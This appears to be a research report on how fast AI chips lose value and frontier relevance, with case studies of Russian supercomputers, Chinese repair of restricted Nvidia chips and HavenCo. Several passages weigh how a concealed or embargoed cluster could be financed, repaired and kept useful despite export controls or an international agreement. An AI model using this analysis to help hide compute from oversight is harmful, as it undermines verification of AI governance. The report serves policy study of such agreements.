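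Silicon Data sells this resale-value data. Bank of America and Citi, two banks that might lend against chips, have invested in the company, according to the *LLM Token Expenditure Index* on its website. An outside check would be welcome, though these interests don't make the numbers wrong.

eBay prices show much larger losses on old chips than Silicon Data's figures above. Cao and colleagues found V100s at $60, 99.4 percent below the $10,000 launch price, and A100s at $1,900, 84 percent below $12,000. Three differences explain most of the conflict. The V100 is a generation older than anything in Silicon Data's figures. The paper came out in August, but its prices date from March, before the recovery in rents. The $1,900 price is for the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, while the same paper lists the 80-gigabyte version at $5,800, and Standard Mobile Company quoted $2,800 to $4,500 for used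 A100s in April.

Cao and colleagues also fit a curve to their prices:

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price and t is the number of months since release. For the A100, τ is 61.7 and β is 4.66. A β above 1 means the card loses a larger share of its value each month as it ages. The curve gives about $2,000 for March 2026, close to the price on eBay, but $850 for September, or 7 percent of the launch price. Silicon Data put the A100 at about 25 percent by then. The V100 curve gives roughly $600 for July 2024, when the team bought its own V100s for $170 each.

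The A100 took nearly six years to lose about as much value as Luria expected a chip to lose in three or four. The V100 suggests how far its price may eventually fall. After eight years, during a shortage, a working V100 cost about as much as a restaurant meal. By October, the 32-gigabyte version had begun to sell at a premium of about $200, which suggests that memory matters a good deal to demand for old chips.

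### What a buyer outside regulation pays

Old chips lower the upfront cost of a cluster. In March 2026 the whole 128-card V100 cluster would have cost $22,000, against $600,000 for a server with eight B200s. But the V100 cluster produced only a twenty-fifth as many tokens per second when running a 70-billion-parameter model, so the hardware saving per token is small. It also used about 40 times as much electricity per token, which makes V100s a very poor choice for a concealed cluster that has to keep its power use low. Used 80-gigabyte A100s are a better bargain. For the same output, they cost about a third as much as B200s, not counting their servers, and use 2.4 times as much electricity.

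The prices above are from the open market. In China, a server with eight B300s sold for $2.8 million in October 2026, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. (The article calls it a rack, but $600,000 is the price of an eight-chip server.) Replacement theory implies that an owner who pays 4.7 times the normal price should keep each chip about 2.2 times as long.

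The premium on older chips is smaller. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from the Chinese price-reporting company SMM, records a September asking price of 3.4 million yuan, or about $500,000, for an eight-chip H100 server. The table compares the cost of 10,000 H100s with the cost of enough B300s to do the same work. The open-market H100 figure is based on the March price of $18,500 plus 38 percent for the rest of the server.

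| Hardware | Open market | China, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 used H100s | $255 million | $620 million |
| B300s for the same eight-bit work | $330 million | $1.5 billion |
| B300s for the same four-bit work | $165 million | $770 million |

On these prices, B300s are the best choice for four-bit work on the open market. In China, H100s are the best choice for either kind of work, if the power is available. The Chinese column depends on one asking price and one reported sale, so the ratios could easily be off by half.

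Rents in China show no such premium. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) lists an H100 server in northwest China on a one-year lease at 87,000 yuan a month, or about $2.20 per chip per hour, which is below the index price of $2.74 a week later. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which may hold down rents in China. Nvidia is limiting this by telling its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms.

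The 3.4 million yuan price equals 40 months of rent, before running costs, at 85,000 yuan a month, the highest rent SMM recorded for an H100 server in the Yangtze River Delta that September. Anyone who pays it either badly wants to own an H100 or expects it to stay useful until at least 2030, which is a long economic life for an embargoed owner to expect from a chip released in 2022.

### Chips as collateral

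Resale value also determines how much an owner can borrow, because a lender who accepts chips as collateral can seize and sell them if the borrower stops paying. PC Gamer's *Startups are using Nvidia's AI GPUs as collateral to secure loans* reported in 2025 that the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed up to $9.9 billion against H100s and that its rival Fluidstack had raised over $10 billion the same way. IREN says it has raised $6.5 billion of GPU financing since May 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* reports that Huang wants more lenders to treat chips as a "financeable asset", which would help Nvidia sell more of them.

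Companies in Shanghai have used embargoed chips as loan collateral even though they can't openly resell them, so an owner doesn't necessarily have to pay cash for a whole cluster. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a November 2026 Bloomberg investigation of loan filings carried by The Straits Times, reports that one company pledged a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). A related company borrowed 200 million yuan against restricted Nvidia chips.

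The first loan, for $14 million, is several times what such a rack costs outside China. But at the black-market price of $350,000 per chip, the rack would be worth about $25 million, so the loan looks like ordinary secured lending. The lender needs to be able to sell the chips, and China's gray market seems good enough for that.

A concealed cluster has no resale market, because selling its chips would expose it. Using them as collateral for a loan would also expose it. Bloomberg identified the Shanghai rack by entering a serial number from the loan filing into a public warranty database. The owner of a concealed cluster could still borrow against the state's general credit.

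## Training records: how long a chip stays at the frontier

The A100 cost more to rent in October 2026 than it had in January, yet AI companies appear to have stopped training their largest models on it. Failure records and rents show whether a chip still works and earns money, but not how long it can keep its owner among the leading AI companies. That depends mostly on how much computing those companies buy next.

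### Epoch AI's study of chip designs

Epoch AI measured chips' frontier lives by matching its database of AI models to its database of chips. It counted a model as frontier if, when published, the model was among the ten largest by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. A chip's frontier life runs from its public release to the publication of the last known frontier model that used it. The analysis excludes consumer graphics cards.

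Fourteen chip designs had trained a frontier model. Because some of them might train more, Epoch AI dropped the two designs with a frontier model from the previous seven months. It chose seven months because 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design, from Nvidia's V100 on, were shorter than that.

| Chip designs | Number | Median life | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
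| V100 and newer, frontier models | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 |
| Older than the V100, frontier models | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 |
| All designs, frontier models | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 |
| V100 and newer, any notable model | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3 to 6.5 |

Epoch AI treats 3.9 years as the main result. Before the V100, developers used many kinds of chip for their largest training runs, and each design trained 2.1 frontier models on average, compared with 9.3 from the V100 onward. The last row has a lower median because it includes unpopular chips that developers soon stopped using.

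Preferring the newer chips is reasonable, but it leaves a sample of only five designs, including the A100 and Google's TPU v4. If these were a random sample of modern designs, the range from the shortest time to the longest, here 2.3 to 4.5 years, would contain the true median about 94 percent of the time. The sample isn't random, because a few companies make nearly all the chips and a few others train nearly all the models. Adding back the two designs that Epoch AI dropped could change the sample median, but it would stay within the same range however long those two last.

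Epoch AI identified the chips behind 64 of 88 frontier models. It narrowed down the possibilities for the other 24 and found that 15 couldn't change the result, leaving nine that could. It also mentions a total of 149 frontier models without explaining how that fits with the count of 88. A newly identified model could extend a retired chip's time at the frontier but never shorten it, so the gaps probably make frontier lives look too short. Publication dates have the opposite effect, because developers often announce a model weeks or months after training it.

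On the median, an owner who buys a chip two years after its release gets less than two years of frontier training from it.

### The Hopper chips in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used Hopper chips, including all of the top seven, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Most recent frontier models had also used Hopper. IFP knew of no published model that had used Blackwell, although Nvidia had begun shipping the B200 about a year earlier, so a chip can ship for about a year before any published model is known to have used it.

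IFP expected Hopper to stay relevant for frontier training throughout 2026, because earlier generations had remained relevant for roughly four years. The four-year figure probably comes from Epoch AI's study rather than from a separate measurement.

The count of 18 in 20 exaggerates Hopper's position. IFP probably took it from a database of GPU clusters that, by Epoch AI's estimate, covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch AI has since replaced the database with one that tracks whole sites. IFP itself estimates that Hopper made up only about 35 percent of combined Hopper and Blackwell computing power at the end of 2025. The largest site at that time was Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses. Anthropic trains on Amazon's Trainium chips, so a list of GPU clusters would probably have left the site out.

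Nobody appears to have repeated IFP's count for 2026, but other figures show the shift to Blackwell. The Decoder (2026) reported in January that, by Epoch AI's estimates, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 percent, though revenue reflects purchases rather than chips in use. In June, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked 100,128 Blackwell GPUs in service in Nvidia's combined Grace-Blackwell systems, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million on order or announced. IFP had estimated 3.1 million installed Blackwells of all kinds by the end of 2025, so public lists of clusters seem to include only a few percent of new chips.

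IFP also expects chips to spend less time at the frontier because of Nvidia's faster release schedule. This is plausible but untested. The H100 reached the median frontier life of 3.9 years in about autumn 2026, and under Epoch AI's rule, its frontier life is over only after seven months without a new frontier model trained on it.

### How fast a fixed cluster falls behind

A chip design can stay at the frontier for four years because companies keep building larger clusters with it. A cluster that can't grow has no such help. If the leading clusters grow by a factor of g each year, a fixed cluster that matched the leader on its opening day has a share of

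1 / g^t

of the leader's speed after t years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, from April 2025, puts g at 2.5 for systems that ranked in the top ten when they opened. After four years, 2.5⁴ is 39, and the fixed cluster has one thirty-ninth of the leader's speed.

The result is sensitive to which clusters count as leaders.

| Growth of | Factor per year | Fixed cluster's share after 2 years | After 4 years |
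|---|---|---|---|
| Leading public-sector systems, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 28% | 7.7% |
| Top-ten systems, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 16% | 2.6% |
| Leading company systems, 2019–2025 | 2.7 | 14% | 1.9% |
| Largest single site, August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3 | 9% | 0.8% |

The last row is an update from Epoch AI, which fitted the trend to only ten observations. When it varied the estimates to allow for errors, the annual growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. At those rates, a fixed cluster would be at 3.6 to 0.15 percent of the frontier after four years. A site is also not always a single training cluster.

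Google's Papillion site is close to a real example of a cluster that stays the same size. In August 2024 it was the largest site in Epoch AI's data, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for May 2026 was still 80,000, about a tenth of the 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site. This fits growth of 3.3 times a year, though partly because Papillion is the first point on the trend line.

Summit, the V100 machine at Oak Ridge, fell behind more slowly. It was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, and by March 2025 xAI's Colossus had over 50 times its performance, which is growth of about 1.9 times a year. Summit was unusually large for its time, so it started further ahead.

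New hardware doesn't guarantee a place among the leaders either. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected in June, Horinger has about 77,000, slightly fewer than Papillion had more than two years earlier.

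The growth also comes in jumps. Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the owner of Colossus 2 could add nothing for a year and stay near the top. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, when an unchanged Colossus 2 would have 30 percent of Hyperion's computing capacity.

Replacing old chips would only partly keep a cluster from falling behind. The yearly growth of 2.5 times comes equally from 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times as much speed per chip. An owner who put the newest model in every slot each year, but never added a slot, would still fall to about 15 percent of the leader in four years. Newer chips would supply a factor of about 6.5 of the 39-fold growth over those four years, and the owner would have to expand the cluster sixfold to supply the rest.

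From 2019 to 2025, the largest company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. At that ratio, a cluster that led when new could still complete the largest current run as quickly as the run's developer until the leading cluster was ten times as fast. That takes two and a half years if the leading cluster's speed grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and just under two years if it grows by a factor of 3.3. The ratio leaves out the experiments that come before the final run, which an owner with one aging cluster would also have to fit in.

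The owner could also train for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Stretching a three-month run to nine months triples the available compute, which makes up for about 14 months of growth at 2.5 times a year. But the owner can do this only once, and the leaders can also lengthen their runs until they reach the same limit, probably around 2027.

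### What better training methods give back

A fixed cluster doesn't slow down when faster ones are built. The cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in two weeks in 2020 would still need two weeks, even though Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could do it in under two hours. The older cluster may even be able to train a model of the same quality faster, because researchers keep finding ways to reach that quality with fewer calculations.

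A common estimate for language models is that training methods become three times more efficient each year. If that holds for four years, the same cluster will have 3⁴ = 81 times its original effective computing. If the leaders use the same methods, their effective computing grows by 39 × 81, or about 3,200 times, so the fixed cluster still ends up 39 times behind.

It helps to convert this gap into time. The leader's effective computing grows 7.5 times a year (2.5 × 3) and the fixed cluster's grows three times. After t years, the fixed cluster matches what the leader could do at time s, where

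7.5^s = 3^t, so s ≈ 0.55·t

After four years, s is 2.2, so the owner can train models that the leaders could have trained 1.8 years earlier. If methods improve only twofold a year, the delay is 2.3 years, and if they don't improve at all, it is four years.

The threefold estimate is a few years old and may no longer hold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a slightly slower rate for image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That is a factor of 2.5 a year, or 40 over four years. The paper also reports that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, though part of that came from cheaper hardware.

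In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Epoch AI based this on chip sales and an index of inference performance, so much of the difference probably comes from newer chips that suit agents better. Because a cluster of old chips would miss that improvement, its share of the world's agent capacity would have dropped over the year to 22 percent of what it was, rather than the 38 percent implied by the growth in raw computing capacity.

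Training in four-bit arithmetic would also need newer chips than Hopper. IFP found no flagship model whose training had used Blackwell's extra four-bit speed by the end of 2025, but if four-bit training became routine, Hopper owners would miss out on that gain.

The owner also has to learn the new methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Discoveries now spread through leaks, independent rediscovery, and employees who change companies. A Chinese company can hire those employees and read what its rivals publish. A secret project has much more trouble hiring, so a gain of 81 times is closer to an upper limit for it than to a forecast. If its yearly gain were 1.5 times instead of three, its cluster would do only five times as much after four years.

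### Access to a capability and the lead

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys a better model each year, which helps the largest spenders too.

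In one example, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all want capability X. The large investor gets it first, the company gets it after further improvements, and the individual gets it last. By then, the large investor has moved on to something better, and the order of the three hasn't changed.

Their formula shows what a fixed cluster misses. If i is the money spent on training compute, hardware turns it into a number of calculations f_h(i), and training methods turn those calculations into performance:

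p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. An investor who spends the same amount on current hardware every year benefits from both, but the owner of a fixed cluster has already bought the chips and benefits only from f_a. The access effect still applies to that owner, but more slowly.

Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to be larger in practice than in the simple version, because leaders keep increasing their spending and keep their best methods to themselves. The advantage can also shrink, as it did in recognizing handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and a better cluster has been of little use since. In zero-sum contests such as algorithmic trading, however, a small lead can be worth a lot, and a system two years behind may be worth nothing.

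Anyone with enough chips can also get a capability without training, by running an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. That is far less than the 1.8-year delay of the four-year-old cluster, so its owner would do better to adapt a downloaded model than to train one from scratch. This only works while developers keep releasing strong models, and an agreement strict enough to drive a cluster into hiding might well restrict those releases.

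### Which goals survive

An old cluster can still train any model it could train when new. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes 40 percent utilization for large runs. At that rate, 10,000 H100s, each capable of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, complete 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than that. If the cluster loses 2 percent of its chips a year, the same run takes 32 days after four years, and better methods should make the resulting model considerably stronger than GPT-4.

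Some specialized models need far less computation to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 could do in three days on the same assumptions. They note that similar tools could help design biological weapons. For a state with that goal, a cluster's age hardly matters, even if an older cluster delivers the capability two years late. Pilz and colleagues also think that leading companies can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding software vulnerabilities first, but that biology may favor the attacker.

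A cluster can keep making money after it loses the record. Colossus 1 held it in February 2025 with 200,000 H100-equivalents, and by mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Anthropic as its user. Anthropic reportedly declined to renew a lease on 50,000 H200s, which are probably part of Colossus 1 because the site has exactly that number. The owner can still rent them out, though perhaps for less.

The owner does lose the chance to be first. A cluster that runs at a thirty-ninth of the leader's speed is too slow for a military program that wants better models than its rivals, or for a company that sells the best model on the market. It is also too slow for a project that wants to use AI to speed up AI research, which needs computing to run many experiments and many copies of its models at once. Downloading someone else's model doesn't provide that computing.

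But this decline happens only because other clusters grow. If an international agreement froze the size of every monitored cluster, g would be 1, and a concealed cluster would lose its share of the leader's speed only as its chips failed, about 8 percent of them in four years at 2 percent attrition a year. Any progress in training methods would still make the concealed cluster more capable. The short time a chip stays at the frontier is therefore a weak safeguard for such an agreement, because the agreement would lengthen that time.

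## Case reports: computing centres cut off from normal chip supply

A few operators have run computing centers without normal access to new chips or outside normal jurisdiction, and their experience can be used to check the calculations so far. Western governments barred sales of advanced chips to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Chinese owners lost legal access to Nvidia's best chips later that year. HavenCo, which began hosting servers on a sea fort off the English coast in 2000, could buy any equipment it liked, but it is included because it tried to run a commercial computing center beyond the reach of national laws and its finances are unusually well documented.

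### Russia on the TOP500

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a very large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Speeds are given in petaflops, and one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

Seven Russian machines were on the TOP500 list in November 2021, and Russia rose from 11th to 8th place by total speed, according to ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). The table gives their ranks then and in the June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026).

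| Machine | Owner | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex (search company) | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 40 | 161 |
| Christofari Neo | Sberbank | 43 | 167 |
| Christofari | Sberbank | 72 | Below 200 |
| Lomonosov-2 | Moscow State University | 241 | Off the list |
| Grom | MTS (phone company) | 294 | Off the list |

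Lomonosov-2 runs at about 2.5 petaflops, and Grom is slower. Both fall short of the 2.66 petaflops needed to enter the June 2026 list, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

These falls in rank don't show that the machines have worn out. A machine with a fixed score loses places only when other owners install faster ones, and the list seems to carry old scores forward without a new test. Chervonenkis's score in the 2026 list is 21.53 petaflops, exactly what Yandex announced in 2021. Its rank could be the same even if every chip in it had failed in 2024.

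Owners who could buy chips freely also have machines with older GPUs in this part of the ranking. The four Russian machines ranked between 101 and 167 all use A100s, as do four Microsoft clusters at ranks 129 to 132, just above Galushkin. Nvidia still has an A100 machine at 194 and a V100 machine at 199.

Russia differs from these owners because no newer machines have appeared beside its old ones. The same five computers led a September 2022 ranking of systems in the former Soviet states, according to ICT.Moscow's *Yandex Supercomputers Top Ranking of CIS Computer Systems* (2022). In June 2025, Chervonenkis was 79th in the world and still first in Russia. A year later, the only Russian machines between ranks 101 and 200 were the four from 2021. Kazakhstan, a much smaller economy, had two machines with H200s in that range.

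The November 2026 list can't have changed these ranks much, because it added just 27 machines, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). The new machines alone could have pushed Chervonenkis no lower than 128th, though upgrades to existing machines could have moved it down a few more places.

Nebius, a Dutch company led by Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh, kept its access to chips. Its first supercomputer runs in a converted Yandex data center near Helsinki. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Co-Founder Volozh's Dutch Tech Firm Unveils Second Supercomputer* (2025) gives the company's next machine a peak speed of 338 petaflops, against 29 for Chervonenkis. That is 11.5 times the peak speed of the best machine Russia has listed. Part of the gap is probably due to money and customers, which Nebius could also find more easily outside Russia.

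### No new machines, or none reported?

Owners choose whether to submit a machine to the TOP500, so a machine missing from the list may still exist. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, first entered the list in June 2026, at No. 1 with 2,198 petaflops. It contains 45,360 custom-designed processors, so it must have taken years to prepare. The November list includes no other large Chinese machine, although estimates of China's AI hardware run into the millions of H100-equivalents. The list therefore misses nearly all of China's AI computing, and it could be missing a good deal of Russia's.

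Yandex's web page *Supercomputers* still presents only the three machines from 2021 and gives Chervonenkis's rank from that year. A company would normally want to advertise a bigger machine, so this is evidence that Yandex hasn't built one. The evidence is weak because a Russian company with new restricted chips would have a reason to keep quiet about them.

Kuleshov and Nikitenko (2026), in *An Approach to Analyzing the Entries of HPC Systems in Supercomputer Ratings*, write that no convenient tool existed for tracking when Russian systems entered the world supercomputer rankings, how long they stayed and how their positions changed. They built one as an extension of Russia's national ranking. It may help trace the history of listed machines, but it can't find unlisted ones.

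The listed machines are small by the standards of AI companies. Chervonenkis has 1,592 A100s. If the other three A100 machines have the same peak speed per chip, the four have about 4,600 A100s in total, or 1,450 H100-equivalents. Together they would need about 200 days for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, compared with 29 days for 10,000 H100s. Yandex says it uses its machines for search, an AI assistant and film translation, and it seems unlikely that a company with those products would have added no AI hardware in five years. Most likely, Russia has added some unlisted hardware, but far less than Nebius has added.

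There is no public record of repairs to the Russian machines, so their condition has to be estimated from the failure records of other machines. At 2 percent attrition a year, Chervonenkis would still have about 1,440 of its GPUs after five years, and at 9 percent about 990. Replacing 2 percent a year would take 32 cards, which would cost about $185,000 at the March 2026 second-hand price of $5,800 for an 80-gigabyte A100. The machine draws 583 kilowatts, so its electricity would cost about $510,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Russia's largest bank or search company could pay several times these amounts without difficulty.

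The Russian case is consistent with the claim that owners without legal supply fall behind. It doesn't confirm the stronger claim that their clusters deteriorate, because outsiders don't know how many of the chips still work.

### Repairing restricted chips in China

Much more is known about repairs in China. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a July Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes about a dozen small companies that repair Nvidia AI chips. Most of the work is on H100s, which were never legal to sell in China, and A100s, which were legal for about two years. Nvidia can't legally service restricted chips in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces defective GPUs under warranty.

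Two firms in Shenzhen gave details of their repair work. The larger had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so strong that its owners set up a separate company, which now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. It has a 256-server test room where engineers can check repaired chips under data-center conditions, and it charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. The smaller firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It can handle up to 200 chips a month and charges about 10 percent of the original selling price, or roughly $3,000 for a $30,000 H100.

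Repair work includes testing software, replacing fans and other broken parts, and finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory. Most of these faults are in the parts around the processor. A workshop can't make a new Nvidia processor, so a GPU with a dead processor is probably useful only for spare parts.

Repair costs far less than replacement. In September 2026 a seller in China was asking 425,000 yuan per chip for an H100 server, and the larger firm's repair prices are 2 to 5 percent of that. An H100 on a one-year lease in northwest China brings in nearly 11,000 yuan a month, so even the more expensive repair costs less than two months' rent.

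Industry sources told Reuters that some H100s and A100s in China have run around the clock for years and now fail more often. They said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. That is the time until the first repair, whereas the often-quoted lifespan of three to five years refers to how long a chip lasts. On that schedule and at the larger firm's prices, repairs cost between $280 and $1,400 per chip a year. The allowance in the replacement example was $900, or 3 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip.

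The two-to-five-year figure is probably too short for chips in general. People who repair GPUs see only the ones that break, and they gain if owners expect breakdowns. The capacity of the workshops gives a rough check:

1. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases at about 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s, all of which the US has since restricted.
2. Epoch AI's median estimate adds 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. Counting half of the 2025 chips gives a total of about 740,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China by the middle of that year.
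3. If each needed repair every two to five years, owners would have had 150,000 to 370,000 broken chips a year.
4. A dozen firms that each repaired 350 chips a month, the average for the two in Shenzhen, could handle about 50,000.

The workshops could therefore repair between a seventh and a third of the chips that would break if the sources' estimate is right. Large owners may do their own repairs, and many of the chips were too new to have broken. But chips also probably break less often than the repairers say. Fifty thousand repairs a year would be about 7 percent of the stock, and repairs by the two known firms alone would be 1 percent of it. This fits the range in the failure records only loosely, because the number of chips is a guess and both firms gave their maximum capacity.

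Repair matters a lot to an owner who can't buy replacements. If a share a of the chips breaks each year and workshops can fix a fraction r of them, the attrition rate falls to

a · (1 − r)

If 9 percent of the chips break each year, repairing half of the broken ones cuts the annual loss to 4.5 percent and raises the share left after ten years from 39 to 63 percent. The Shenzhen firms gave no success rate for their repairs, so the one-half repair rate is only an illustration.

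An Nvidia spokesperson called the use of restricted products without the company's hardware, software and technical support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, because it wants customers to buy through legal channels. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well engineers from outside Nvidia can fix its hardware. The Shenzhen firms can fix at least several hundred chips a month. It is less clear whether they could keep a cluster of 50,000 chips running well enough for a long training run, since that also depends on networking, drivers and quick diagnosis.

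### How large and how new China's restricted stock is

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 breaks down by year. The ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Amount smuggled into China | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

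The medians for the two years don't add up exactly to the median for the whole period, as is normal for such estimates. ChinaTalk's estimate of the total is lower, at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.35 million. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both draw on the same earlier estimate for 2024, which weakens the support they give each other. The best-documented part is the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, though courts have not yet tested most of those allegations.

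If these figures are even roughly right, the restricted stock was getting younger, whereas a fleet cut off from new chips should get a year older every year. About three-quarters of the stock's computing power had arrived within the previous year. The average computing power of a smuggled chip rose from 0.9 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 in 2025, because about half the chips in 2025 were Blackwells.

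The new supply was also far larger than needed to replace failed chips. At 9 percent attrition, about 15,000 of the 169,000 chips from 2024 would fail each year, and 280,000 arrived in 2025, or 18 times as many. These figures use median estimates, but even if the 2024 stock was at the top of Epoch AI's range and the 2025 supply at the bottom, the new chips would have outnumbered the failures by almost three to one.

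Neither estimate subtracts chips that have since failed, as ChinaTalk notes about its own. The correction would be small because the chips are so new. At attrition rates of 2 to 9 percent, 2 to 7 percent of the total would have failed by the end of 2025 if chips arrived evenly through each year. The uncertainty about how many chips arrived is much larger.

Smuggled chips are also only one of China's sources of computing. ChinaTalk's 2026 count, which its author expects to be right only within a factor of ten, gives:

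| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented from data centers abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | More than 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million |

Huawei made most of the domestic chips, about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Together they equal about 700,000 H100s on paper. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach their rated speeds, and the quality of their software is also uncertain. Even at half their rated speed, Huawei's chips would match the computing power of all the smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that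 ChinaTalk counts inside China.

Both the amount of hardware in China and its average speed have risen since the restrictions began, which contradicts the claim that clusters decline without legal supply.

Chinese owners paid for the smuggled chips themselves. In mid-2025, a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan in China. At that price, 280,000 chips would cost about $15 billion, but half of them were older and cheaper models, so the total for 2025 was probably nearer $10 billion. Only a large economy can spend that much on smuggled hardware in a year, and this spending was for expansion. Replacing only the 15,000 chips that might have failed would have cost about $800 million at the B200 price, and many of those could have been repaired instead for a few thousand dollars each.

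### HavenCo's ten customers

Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, tells the history of a much smaller venture. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied an abandoned wartime fort in the North Sea and in 1967 declared it the independent Principality of Sealand. No government recognized it, and in 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which took in the fort. In 2000, two American programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, founded HavenCo to host servers there for customers who wanted to keep their data out of reach of national laws.

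HavenCo's business plan forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. The company ended up with about ten customers, most of them online gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, so ten customers on that plan would have paid $90,000 a year. To reach $65 million at that price, HavenCo would have needed about 7,200 customers.

HavenCo's fiber-optic link to England was late, and its provider later went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. HavenCo had to rely on a satellite link of 128 kilobits a second, about the speed of a good home connection at the time. When attackers flooded the site with traffic, it sometimes went down for days.

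Equipment was not HavenCo's problem. The press described a tower full of servers in rooms flooded with nitrogen, but Lackey later admitted that there was no nitrogen and the tower had never been full. HavenCo hid the rooms from visitors because there was nothing to see. Its location was expensive because everything had to come by boat, and Lackey estimated that hosting a server on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land.

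Few customers had any reason to pay HavenCo's prices. A company that moved its data to Sealand still had to obey courts in the countries where it did business. It often had to incorporate in those countries to take payments, and then it usually rented servers there too. Criminals could rent a server elsewhere with a stolen credit card. HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client, the Tibetan government in exile, later moved its website to a host in Arkansas.

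By 2002 the company was covering its day-to-day costs but not its debts, which included large payments promised to the Bates family. That May the family rejected a plan to stream films from Sealand because it feared bad publicity. Lackey decided to leave, and in November the family took over HavenCo's operations. He says the family then shut him out and that HavenCo owed him $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this account and says he, too, put in a lot of work for almost no return. The HavenCo website went offline in 2008.

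The lack of customers hurt HavenCo most, and poor connections made things worse. HavenCo finally broke with Sealand over who controlled the site, a risk that calculations of chip life don't cover. An owner who puts a cluster in a friendly jurisdiction depends on the host remaining friendly. HavenCo's business plan listed only one risk from Sealand, a breach of contract by the Bates family, and described it as unlikely.

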